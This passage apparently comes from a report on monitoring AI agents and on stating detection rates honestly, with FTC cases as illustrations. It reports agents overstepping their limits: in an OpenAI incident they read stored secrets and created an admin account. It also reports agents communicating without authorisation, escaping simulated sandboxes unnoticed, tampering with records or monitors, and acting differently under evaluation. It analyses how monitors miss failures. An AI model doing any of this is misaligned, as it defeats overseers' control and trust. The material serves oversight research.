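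Staff went further in their response on July 5, but they treated the problem as a fault in one service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling it didn't know how significant the communication between agents was, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Staff fixed the known weaknesses, and the evaluations restarted two days later.

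From July 8 to 13, by contrast, OpenAI didn't detect what was happening. The monitors that read its models' reasoning didn't cover these evaluations. The company's next alert came six days after the break-in ended and concerned its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

On July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. In that time, agents were reading stored secrets from OpenAI's own systems by 14:43, 956 in all, and one of them created an administrator account at 16:48.

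OpenAI's response time depends on when the count starts. It began to stop the agents within six hours of the alert on July 19, but more than eight days after the compromise of Hugging Face began and 22 days after the alert on June 27.

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors, had they been running, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitors on exactly this kind of behavior, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch the next incident early. A page also doesn't guarantee a response, even when it reaches the right people, as the alert of June 27 did.

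OpenAI's new rules address that weakness more directly. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps go to plan, the pause comes within about an hour of the flag, not counting any time the activity ran before the monitor flagged it.

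Responders who are unsure should now also stop the activity by default. On June 27 they had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause it if the alert had counted as severe. OpenAI is also working on software to end evaluations when nobody answers a page.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

An alarm can come before the harm if the check runs before an action takes effect, because the agent has to wait for the result. OpenAI offers a check like this in Codex. It is called auto-review, and it has another model review tool calls that need elevated permissions. The evaluations in July didn't use auto-review. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

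If an agent's run has 40 steps of ten seconds each, waiting two seconds for a check at every step lengthens the run from six minutes and 40 seconds to eight minutes. Schirmer and colleagues note that running a separate model at every step may also cost too much.

False alarms then interrupt real work. Anthropic's auto mode wrongly flags only 0.4% of harmless tool calls, but if these mistakes were independent, about 15% of harmless runs with 40 calls would have at least one false alarm. The agent can often find another route, so the interruption may matter little. At the 5% false-alarm rate per check in Gao's example, the monitor would interrupt 87% of such runs, and users would soon want to switch it off.

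Reviewing a run afterwards doesn't slow the agent down. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a paper on early warnings for agents, compares recorded runs to an aircraft's black box and a live monitor to a cockpit alarm. A black box can't save the flight it records, but investigators use it to make later flights safer.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterward may deter people from misusing it, if they expect to be caught. It is less clear whether review deters agents. An agent usually starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so a reprimand won't change how it behaves in later runs. To do that, the company has to retrain it or restrict what it can do. An agent that expected a review might behave better, or it might try harder to hide what it did.

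Review can also help an agent correct its mistakes. In one experiment, Dubey took runs that simple checks had flagged for wrong answers, returned the agent to the last point where it had gathered facts, and told it which check had failed. The agent then corrected 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 16% when it simply tried again. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%, for about one extra model call per run. But Dubey only had to rewind a conversation, whereas a company can't take back an email that a customer has read or a copy of its data on somebody else's server.

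The strongest argument for later review is that a company can learn from it. After the July incident, OpenAI went back through old training records and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during one training run. A check on a single action could not have shown that trend. Recorded runs can also improve live monitoring. *PrefixGuard* uses past runs and their outcomes to train a monitor that warns before a run ends.

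Many companies will want a blocking check for actions that nobody can undo and later review for everything else. This works only if the company can identify those irreversible actions in advance. Auto mode couldn't identify them in the two cases from *Shall We Approve?*, where the damage came from commands the user had requested.

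## Whether a rate measured in tests holds in use

A company measures its monitor's detection rate on past or invented runs, then quotes the figure to customers who will use the agent next month. The figure will hold only if the new runs resemble the ones in the test.

### How exchangeability fails

A calibrated alarm threshold relies on exchangeability, the assumption that past and future runs come from the same source. This assumption fails when new runs tend to score higher or lower than old ones, either because the mix of runs has changed or because similar runs now get different scores.

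| What changes | What may happen |
|---|---|
| The model behind the agent | The agent makes different mistakes and describes its work in different words |
| The agent's instructions | Actions that used to be rare become routine |
| The tools | Runs contain actions that no calibration run contained |
| The users | Rare kinds of task become common |
| The monitor | The same run gets a different score |
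| The agent's awareness of monitoring | The agent acts one way in tests and another in use |

Even turning the monitor on changes the conditions agents work under. If the company calibrated a blocking monitor on runs recorded without one, those runs don't show how agents look for another route after being blocked. Detection rates also fall when someone tries to avoid detection. Some changes improve the rate, but the company can't tell whether it has improved or worsened without measuring again.

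### How 95% becomes 60%

A detection rate is an average over different kinds of failure, so it can change even if the monitor's performance on each kind stays the same. Suppose a monitor catches 97.5% of leaked passwords and 35% of wrongful deletions. The company tests it on 1,000 planted failures, mostly leaked passwords because they are easy to invent. In use, most failures are deletions, so the overall detection rate is lower than in the test.

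| | Planted | Caught | Real failures | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked passwords | 960 | 936 | 400 | 390 |
| Wrongful deletions | 40 | 14 | 600 | 210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 | 600 |

The detection rate is 95% in the test and 60% in use. The 95% confidence interval for the test result, about 93.5% to 96.3%, is far above 60% because it covers only the chance variation between sets of tests drawn from the same mix.

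Reporting a separate rate for each kind of failure would avoid this problem, but the company has only 40 tests of deletions, the most common failure in use. Its rate for deletions is therefore the least certain, with an interval from about 21% to 52%.

The monitor's alarms also give a misleading picture of the mix of failures. Leaked passwords make up 65% of the 600 failures it catches but only 40% of all failures. The company can correct this by dividing the count for each kind of failure by its detection rate, which gives 390/0.975 = 400 leaked passwords and 210/0.35 = 600 other failures. The correction needs accurate detection rates, and it can't reveal a kind of failure that the monitor never catches.

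Dubey measured a real monitor with a similar imbalance. The monitor, a language model that judges agents' runs, caught every case in which an agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of cases in which corrupted material had entered its context. It would catch about 95% of failures in a test where 94% of them were goal drift, and 59% if the two kinds were equally common. Dubey had assumed that the monitor would catch 90% of all failures, but the measured rate was 55%.

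### Where test cases come from

Before an agent is in use, developers have no real failures to test a monitor on, so they plant invented ones. The UK's AISI says that showing these resemble harmful activity in deployment is "a difficult, unsolved problem." In AISI's tests, one monitor's miss rate depended heavily on how testers generated the attacks.

Tests with planted failures include only failures that somebody thought of and could write convincingly. These may be easier to catch than real failures if the invented step looks out of place, or harder if the testers deliberately chose difficult cases. Dubey's cheap monitors, which had caught many planted failures, did no better than chance at ranking natural ones, and caught one of three fabricated results. But there were few natural failures, and Dubey had not recalibrated the monitors for those runs, so the difference between planted and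 natural failures may not be the only reason the monitors did worse.

Failures reported by staff are real, but they include only the ones staff noticed. Suppose agents cause 1,000 failures, 200 of them obvious. The monitor catches all the obvious failures and a quarter of the other 800, so its detection rate is 40%. Staff report 20 failures, all obvious. The monitor caught all 20, so its detection rate measured against staff reports is 100%.

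Comparing a monitor's detections with employees' reports gives the true detection rate only if employees are as likely to report the failures the monitor misses as the ones it catches. This is doubtful for an agent that works overnight with nobody watching. Even 200 more reports of obvious failures would not help, because the monitor would catch those too. OpenAI's comparison also has this weakness. A failure that employees reported and the monitor missed would be more informative, because it would reveal a definite gap.

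Past alarms are the most convenient source of test cases, because reviewers have already labelled some of them. But a monitor will score close to 100% on its own confirmed alarms, however many failures it missed. Testing a new monitor on an old one's alarms is only a little better. If the old monitor caught 60% of all failures and the new one catches 95% of those, the new one's true detection rate could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, depending on how well it detects the 40% that the old monitor missed.

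Reviewers may not have labelled all the alarms either. Charnock and colleagues report that when developers use models to monitor training, people review only part of what the models flag. If reviewers pick the alarms that look most serious, the labelled failures will be unusually severe.

When AISI looked for models that cheated in its own evaluations, it estimated its monitor's miss rate on examples of cheating that people had identified. It described its counts as lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cheating. A random sample of unflagged runs avoids the bias of all these sources, but contains very few failures when failures are rare.

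### When models grade the tests

A measured rate also depends on the grader that decides what counts as a failure, which is often a language model. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models as graders. Apollo took real coding sessions and had a model insert five kinds of failure, such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions. The 16 models then graded the severity of 2,904 of these sessions from 1 to 10.

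The grades differed enough to change which runs would raise an alarm. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference grade was 8. GPT-5.5 gave the session 7 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2 because the fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors. In another session, the agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference grade was 2, but GPT-5.5 gave the session 7 and Opus 4.8 gave it 3.

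If a company raised an alarm at 7 or above, GPT-5.5 would catch the production failure but raise a false alarm about the token, while Opus 4.8 would miss the failure but not flag the token. A company that switched from one to the other and kept its threshold would therefore change both its error rates. Even with the same monitor, the rates may depend on the mix of failures. Nearly all the models graded deletions more accurately than average, while most did worst on ignored instructions.

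The reference grades also came from models. Several models produced, reviewed and corrected each grade, knowing which failure Apollo had inserted. A monitor therefore scores well in this study if it agrees with other models, whether or not they are right. Apollo calls this circularity its most important caveat. Apollo adjusted the grading process until the results matched its staff's judgement in 99 of 100 sessions checked by hand. That is reassuring, but agreement on new sessions could be lower if Apollo used the same 100 sessions to make the adjustments.

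Similar models may make the same errors. Opus 4.8's ranking of sessions correlated more closely with Claude Sonnet 5's ranking (0.93) than with the reference ranking (0.90). If similar models set the labels and monitor the agent, they may both rate a harmful run as minor, and the company will count this as a correct decision. Apollo found that averaging grades from different companies' models worked better than asking one model several times. Asking again reduces random error but not the model's bias.

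### Moving a monitor to another agent

Dubey directly tested what happens when a company keeps its monitor but changes the model behind its agent. Dubey calibrated one of the lightweight monitors on healthy runs by an agent built on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, then used it on an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and types of planted failure.

The monitor now scored a failing run above a healthy one only 53% of the time, about the same as chance. It also raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on runs by the Llama agent, it scored the failing run higher 88.5% of the time. So the monitor could work for the new agent, but it had to be recalibrated first.

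Sometimes a monitor's alarm threshold fails but its ranking of runs remains useful. Dubey's monitor caught few failures at its alarm threshold on the agent runs that other researchers had collected, but it still ranked failing runs above healthy ones about 75% of the time. A company that tests only the ranking after a change could easily miss that the alarm now catches few failures.

Small differences in setup can also change the false alarm rate. In one comparison, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy new runs even though the calibration runs had used the same temperature setting. Dubey concludes that each deployment needs its own calibration. Fitting the monitor takes under two seconds, so most of the work is collecting enough healthy runs.

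Fixed checks of facts transferred much better. One set of checks recomputes the total in an agent's answer from the tool results and confirms that the agent made every required call. Applied unchanged to the Llama agent, it caught all 110 failing runs and raised no alarm on 10 healthy ones. It needs no threshold calibration, but it works only on tasks where software can recompute the answer.

### Whether new models are harder to monitor

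A company's detection rate may also fall after a model upgrade because the new model reveals less about what it is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measured how well a monitor could predict specific facts about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on an impossible coding task. Its score is the share of positive cases the monitor identified multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly left unflagged. Unlike precision, this score doesn't depend on how rare positive cases are, but it can still change with the mix of failures.

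Most models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", and longer chains of thought generally made them easier to monitor. Additional reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. But monitors that could read only the agent's actions did much worse than those that could read its reasoning, so the good results depended on models continuing to write down useful reasoning.

Other evidence from the first half of 2026 was also fairly reassuring. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models could do little to control what they wrote while reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a model that drafts whole blocks of text at once instead of one token at a time, and found it about as monitorable as an ordinary model of the same family. This may be partly because the model still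 wrote the blocks in order, so a monitor could follow the reasoning from one to the next.

The experts that AISI consulted were less optimistic about the future. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, published in May) draws on 25 interviews with people from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. In a personal comment on the study, Taylor (2026) called present oversight "Not great, not terrible", but the study concludes that this oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. For example, today's models often reason in readable text, but future ones may not. The study lists more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. These are forecasts, and the experts disagreed about some, including whether models that reason without text will become the norm.

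Evidence of a decline came soon after. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained readable and informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It bases this on two indirect measures: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes.

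On December 2, AISI published its own measurements in Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In its pre-release tests, the institute tracked properties that make models monitorable and found that many were weakening, some faster than it had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that relies on reading a model's written reasoning cannot check how the model solves problems this way.

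In another test, researchers told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they struggled to continue over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test doesn't show how often they would leave such content out in ordinary use.

AISI also had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor could read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, identified only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%.

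The 45% is the share of escape attempts that succeeded and went unnoticed, which is different from the monitor's miss rate. It would rise if a model became better at escaping, even if the monitor caught the same share of escapes. It also excludes the 64% of trials in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all trials. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. But the gap between models is large enough that a company shouldn't assume a rate measured on one model will hold for its successor.

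AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself, but it still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. OpenAI's experience with Astra partly supports the more hopeful view. Its agents sometimes tried to tamper with their own records or weaken internal monitoring, but their written reasoning remained transparent when they did.

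### Agents that notice they are being tested

Some models behave differently when they think they are being watched. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of trials in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model may consider this without acting on it. Anthropic's own audit looked for a stronger effect, in which the model's internal activity showed that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audit found this effect in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

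If an agent behaves better in tests than in use, the company will underestimate how often it misbehaves. The agent's awareness of being tested can't directly affect a detection rate measured on invented transcripts, because the monitor reads the same text whatever the agent would have done. But OpenAI has found that agents write much less reasoning when they know about a monitor. A company that tests its monitor on transcripts from agents that did not know about it may overestimate how much reasoning the monitor will see in use.

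### Keeping a measured rate up to date

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate after every change that could affect the scores. If the company has changed only the monitor, it can run the new version on stored runs and reuse the old labels. If it has changed the agent, it needs new runs. Harmless runs accumulate quickly, so a company that runs its agent often can soon re-establish its limit on false alarms. Real failures are much slower to collect, and the company has no measured detection rate for the new agent until it has enough of them.

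If only the mix of runs has changed, the company can reweight its old runs. In the earlier example, database jobs made up 10% of harmless runs and had a false alarm rate of 32%, against 2% for the rest. If they grow to 40% of harmless runs, the overall rate rises from 5% to 14%. Weighted conformal methods give each old database run a weight of 4, because such runs are now four times as common, and every other run a weight of 2/3. The company then chooses a threshold that keeps the weighted false alarm rate within 5%, with an allowance for the next run as before.

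This restores the limit for the new mix if database jobs still get the same scores as before. But with these weights, 200 old runs provide only about as much information as 100 equally weighted ones. The method can't help with a new kind of job, because there are no old runs of that kind to count more heavily. It is also harder to apply to detection rates, because the company can see how its mix of jobs has changed but not how its mix of failures has.

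With a drift test, the company can detect a change in the scores without any labels. Suppose 5% of old runs scored above the alarm threshold, and the imaginary gambler now bets $1 that the share has risen to 10%. Each new run above the threshold doubles the money, and each run below it multiplies the money by 90/95. As before, raising the alarm when the money reaches $20 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. If the share has risen to 14%, as in the database example, this takes about 65 runs on average. Drew Prinster and colleagues combined this kind of test with weighting in 2025. Their method adjusts to modest changes in the mix and raises an alarm when reweighting can no longer account for the new scores.

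Drift tests are much weaker at detecting a change in rare failures. If ten runs in a million are bad and all ten change to a kind the monitor misses, the scores of the other 999,990 runs stay the same. The detection rate could fall from 95% to zero without the test detecting any drift.

Regular planted tests in live traffic can reveal such a fall, at least for the kinds of failure the company plants. Suppose it plants two failures a day and investigates whenever the monitor misses four or more in a week. A monitor that catches 95% of them would trigger an investigation in 0.4% of weeks. If an update reduced its detection rate to 60%, the chance of an investigation in the first full week would be 88%. The tests also pass through the current logging, filters and review queue, so they can expose faults there. The company has to plant new kinds of failure as it discovers them, so that the tests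 keep up with changes in the real failures.

Since none of these remedies catches every change, a measured rate should also expire after a fixed period, because users and outside systems change without notice, and sooner if the company changes the agent's model, tools or instructions, or the monitor. For chain-of-thought monitoring, Davies and Bearman similarly recommend that developers report five measures alongside their existing safety reports, including the share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor. When they reviewed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, they found that each measure had appeared in at least one company's reports, but no company had reported all five.

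Expiry dates make it harder to collect enough evidence. A company that labels 20 real failures a month needs three months to collect the 59 that can support a claim of "at least 95%". If it changes the agent's model every two months, it will have only 40 failures from each model. Even if the monitor catches all 40, the company can claim only a detection rate of at least 93% for that model, and the claim will expire when the company next changes the model.

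## How an honest claim is worded

A company that has measured its monitor's coverage, delay and error rates still has to describe them to customers, most of whom will read only a sentence or two. Under American law, the company is judged by what those sentences lead a reasonable reader to believe.

### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main American law against deceptive business practices. Its policy statement on advertising (FTC, 1984) requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim, such as a detection rate, before publishing it. A company that publishes without one breaks the law even if the claim later proves true, although the FTC may then decide not to act.

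The FTC requires a company to have at least the level of support its advertisement mentions, so a seller who writes "tests prove" needs tests that prove the claim. If the advertisement doesn't mention a level of support, the FTC weighs several factors, including the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. For a monitor that looks for very rare failures, a false claim may do great harm and good evidence is expensive. That expense doesn't justify a claim without good evidence, because the company can always make a weaker claim.

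The policy also covers implied claims. *Dietary Supplements*, an older FTC guide for another industry, tells advertisers to consider the "net impression" of an advertisement and to support every reasonable interpretation of it. A buyer could reasonably take "continuously monitored" to mean that the company notices trouble at once, so a company that uses the phrase may need evidence that it does so, too.

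The law firm Kelley Drye's guide, *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, says that a test should fit the specific claim and that its results should be significant at the 95% level. But the standards for AI performance claims were still developing in 2025, according to *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*, published by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### Evolv and the scanners that would find all weapons

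Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered scanners that look for weapons on people entering schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After school officials made the system more sensitive, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

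Scanners, like agent monitors, trade missed detections against false alarms. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarizes the complaint as alleging that the scanners missed guns and knives at average settings and lost much of their promised advantage at higher ones. A seller therefore has to quote the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting.

The complaint also concerned a test that Evolv had advertised as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings from the report.

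In December 2024, a judge signed the order proposed in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The order allows Evolv to make claims about detection, false alarms or test results only if it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts. The order also covers implied claims, including any made through a product's name, so a name such as "total agent protection" could need evidence.

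Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the order, but publicly disagreed with them. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) quotes the company as pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology".

### Workado and the 98% detector

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company had not built or tested the model behind it. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from their tests on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing.

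The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts. The 98.3% was a real result for academic text, but Workado applied it to non-academic text too.

The FTC was also careless with these rates. In its announcement of the case, the FTC called 53% the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said that the tool "did no better than a coin toss". But the complaint gives 53.2% as the detection rate, and a coin toss would also flag half of the human texts. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model missed almost half of the AI texts but judged about 96% of the human texts correctly, which is clearly better than a coin toss.

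The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) says the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

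Neither order sets a minimum detection rate. Under this approach, a company may sell a monitor that catches 30% of failures, as long as it doesn't suggest the monitor catches more.

### Newer inquiries and laws

State officials bring similar cases. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that drafts clinical notes for hospitals, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the Texas attorney general's office alleged the figures were "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, according to Healthcare Dive. By the rule of three, supporting such a rate with 95% confidence would require someone to check about 300,000 notes and find no errors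 of that kind. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million notes, so it had enough to check.

In October 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). An unnamed source told Curi that the demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and marketing materials (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). These demands are part of an investigation and don't establish that either company made a false claim.

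California has a narrower rule for developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the law known as SB 53, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from these models or about how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Both bans exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. The state Assembly's analysis of the bill lists this exemption among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

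California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The act's ban on false or misleading statements about such risk could well cover a frontier developer's claim that its monitors would catch agents trying to escape its control. It almost certainly would not cover a claim about catching wrongly deleted files. For most agent monitoring, the FTC's general rule against deceptive claims therefore matters more.

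### The parts of a complete claim

The law requires a company to have evidence but doesn't specify which facts to publish. A claim an outsider could check needs the parts below, which include most of the disclosures GovAI recommends.

| Part | What the company should state | How leaving it out can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | The exact failure the monitor looks for | "Threats" may mean only leaked passwords |
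| Population and denominator | Which agents it covers, and whether it counts runs, tokens or actions | One month's activity can give very different percentages |
| Period | The first and last dates | An old figure looks current |
| Versions | The agent's model, tools and instructions, and the monitor's model and threshold | An upgrade may have changed both error rates |
| Detection rate | Cases caught, cases tested and a confidence bound | 5 out of 5 and 500 out of 500 both become "100%" |
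| False alarm rate | The rate at the same threshold as the detection rate | A monitor that flags every run catches every failure |
| Delay | A high percentile, with its start and end points | An average hides the slow nights |
| Test method | Where the test cases came from and who judged them | Easy tests raise the detection rate |
| Who checked | The checker's name, what they examined and who paid | The seller may have helped design an "independent" test |
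| Exclusions | Systems and kinds of failure that the claim leaves out | Buyers assume the claim covers them |
| Expiry | A date, and the changes that end the claim sooner | The claim outlives the system it describes |

Few advertisements have room for eleven facts, so a company can publish the full list on a web page and shorten it for the advertisement, as long as the short version doesn't make the monitoring sound better than the full list does.

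### Six common claims, reworded

The figures in the new wordings are invented.

"Continuous monitoring" doesn't specify what the company checks or how often. A better claim is, "Software checks every completed run of our billing agents within 15 minutes, and people read the runs it flags." To support this, the company needs to count completed runs using a system other than the monitor and match them with the times in the monitor's log. If one run is missing, "every" is false, so most companies should write "at least 99%" instead.

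A claim of "100% coverage" has the same weakness, and it also doesn't specify what the percentage is of. Rounding can also make it false. A company that examines 99.6% of a million runs has missed 4,000 of them, and should round down. It could write: "From July to September, our monitor examined 99.6% of runs by agents on our servers. We do not monitor agents on customers' own servers." The evidence is again an independent count, plus a list of the systems it excludes. If those systems handle much of the traffic, the company should also give their share.

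"Real-time detection" could refer to the speed of the score, the alarm or the response, and it omits how many cases the monitor misses. The company can report speed and misses together: "In 150 of 200 tests at random times of day and night, our staff received an alarm within ten minutes of the harmful action. The monitor does not block actions." To support this claim, the company needs to plant tests in the live system, including at weekends, and record the time of each action and alarm.

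"Detects 99% of threats" probably comes from a test on known examples, but a buyer will apply it to every threat the agent might pose. A company that ran such a test could instead write: "In September, our monitor caught 297 of 300 simulated attempts to send customer data outside the company, and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless runs." With 95% confidence, this result supports a detection rate of at least 97% for attempts of that kind, which isn't enough to claim 99%. The company also has to keep the test cases, the labels and the results from any earlier times it ran the test.

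A company can truthfully report "no incidents detected" even if its monitor is switched off. The statement is informative only if the company also describes how it searched: "We confirmed no case of data theft between July and September. We also read 3,000 randomly chosen runs that had raised no alarm, and found none." The sample has to come from a complete list of unflagged runs, and the company should test whether its reviewers recognize data theft when they read it. The company should also state that the sample can't rule out data theft in 0.1% of unflagged runs, because few buyers will work this out.

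No amount of monitoring can justify the claim "guaranteed safe". The company can guarantee a precise rule that it enforces at a gate, such as "Our payment gate refuses any payment that would take an agent's monthly total above $100." To make that claim, it needs to have tested the gate, and it must not suggest that the cap covers payments by other routes. In business, "guaranteed" can also mean that the seller will pay if something goes wrong. A company that means this should name the event and the amount.

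### From raw counts to two sentences

Larkfield is an invented company that sells a customer-service agent. The agent can pay refunds, and the monitor looks for refunds that a client's written policy forbids. These are its counts for July to September 2026.

| What Larkfield counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Runs its agents completed | 500,000 |
| Runs on clients' own servers, which have no monitor | 20,000 |
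| Runs that a logging fault lost | 10,000 |
| Runs the monitor examined | 470,000 |
| Runs with an alarm | 2,600 |
| Alarms that reviewers confirmed | 140 |
| Unflagged runs that reviewers read at random | 3,000 |
| Forbidden refunds they found in those 3,000 | 0 |
| Planted tests in September | 300 |
| Planted tests the monitor flagged | 261 |
| Planted tests that reviewers then confirmed | 240 |
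| Planted tests they confirmed within one hour | 210 |
| Planted tests they confirmed within four hours | 228 |

Coverage is 470,000 out of 500,000, or 94%. The reviewers confirmed 240 of the 300 planted tests, or 80%. If the tests are independent, the 95% lower bound is just under 76%, which Larkfield rounds down to 75%. The reviewers rejected 2,460 alarms, so the false alarm rate is about 0.5%. They confirmed 228 of the 240 tests, or 95%, within four hours.

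The random sample provides much weaker evidence. It contained no failures in 3,000 runs, but the monitor could still have missed up to about 470 forbidden refunds among the 467,400 unflagged runs. From the live data alone, Larkfield can claim only that it found at least 23% of forbidden refunds (140 of 610). The 80% figure depends on the planted tests being like real cases, and Larkfield has to say so.

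The tests covered six kinds of forbidden refund, with 50 examples of each. Larkfield did worst on refunds that an agent had split into several small payments, confirming only 22 of 50. Its full technical statement reads:

> From 1 July to 30 September 2026, our refund agents (version 4.2) completed 500,000 runs. Our monitor (version 2.1) examined 470,000, or 94%. It did not examine 20,000 runs on clients' own servers or 10,000 that we lost to a logging fault. It checks only for refunds that a client's written policy forbids, and it does not block them. In September we added 300 invented forbidden refunds, of six kinds, to the monitor's queue. Our staff confirmed 240, or 80% (at least 75%, with 95% confidence). They confirmed 210 of the 240 within an hour and 95% within four hours. They confirmed only 22 of 50 refunds that an agent had split into smaller payments. Real cases may be harder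 to find. On live runs, the monitor raised 2,600 alarms and staff confirmed 140. The false alarm rate was about 0.5%. Staff also read 3,000 random runs without an alarm and found no forbidden refunds, but a sample this size cannot rule out about 470 missed cases. Our auditor checked the run counts but not the tests. This statement expires on 31 December 2026, or when we change the agent or the monitor.

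The public version is much shorter:

> From July to September 2026, our monitor checked 94% of our agents' completed runs for refunds that break a client's policy. In tests in September, we found 80% of the invented examples, so we will probably miss some real ones.

Larkfield chose "found" because "caught" might suggest that it stopped the payment. It used the 94% rather than the 98% for runs on its own servers because clients would expect "our agents" to mean all of them. It added the last clause to explain what the 80% means for clients. If the tests resemble real cases, and forbidden refunds are as common in the unexamined runs as in the rest, Larkfield's agents paid about 186 forbidden refunds that quarter and its staff missed about 46 of them.

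Larkfield could have used the same table to advertise "98% coverage and 99.5% accuracy." Both numbers are correct for some denominator, but a client could reasonably conclude from them that Larkfield finds nearly every forbidden refund, and Larkfield has no evidence that it does.

### Promising an activity or an outcome

"We review every run within an hour" is a promise about an activity. The company controls how many reviewers and computers it has, and it can check its logs to see whether it kept the promise. "We catch every failure" promises an outcome. A single missed failure breaks that promise, and the company may never learn about it, so even years without a known miss wouldn't prove that the company kept the promise.

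A promise to review runs still needs a margin for error. If Larkfield reviewed 99.99% of its 500,000 runs on time, 50 reviews would be late, and it would break a promise to review every run on time. A promise to review 99% on time would leave room for an outage.

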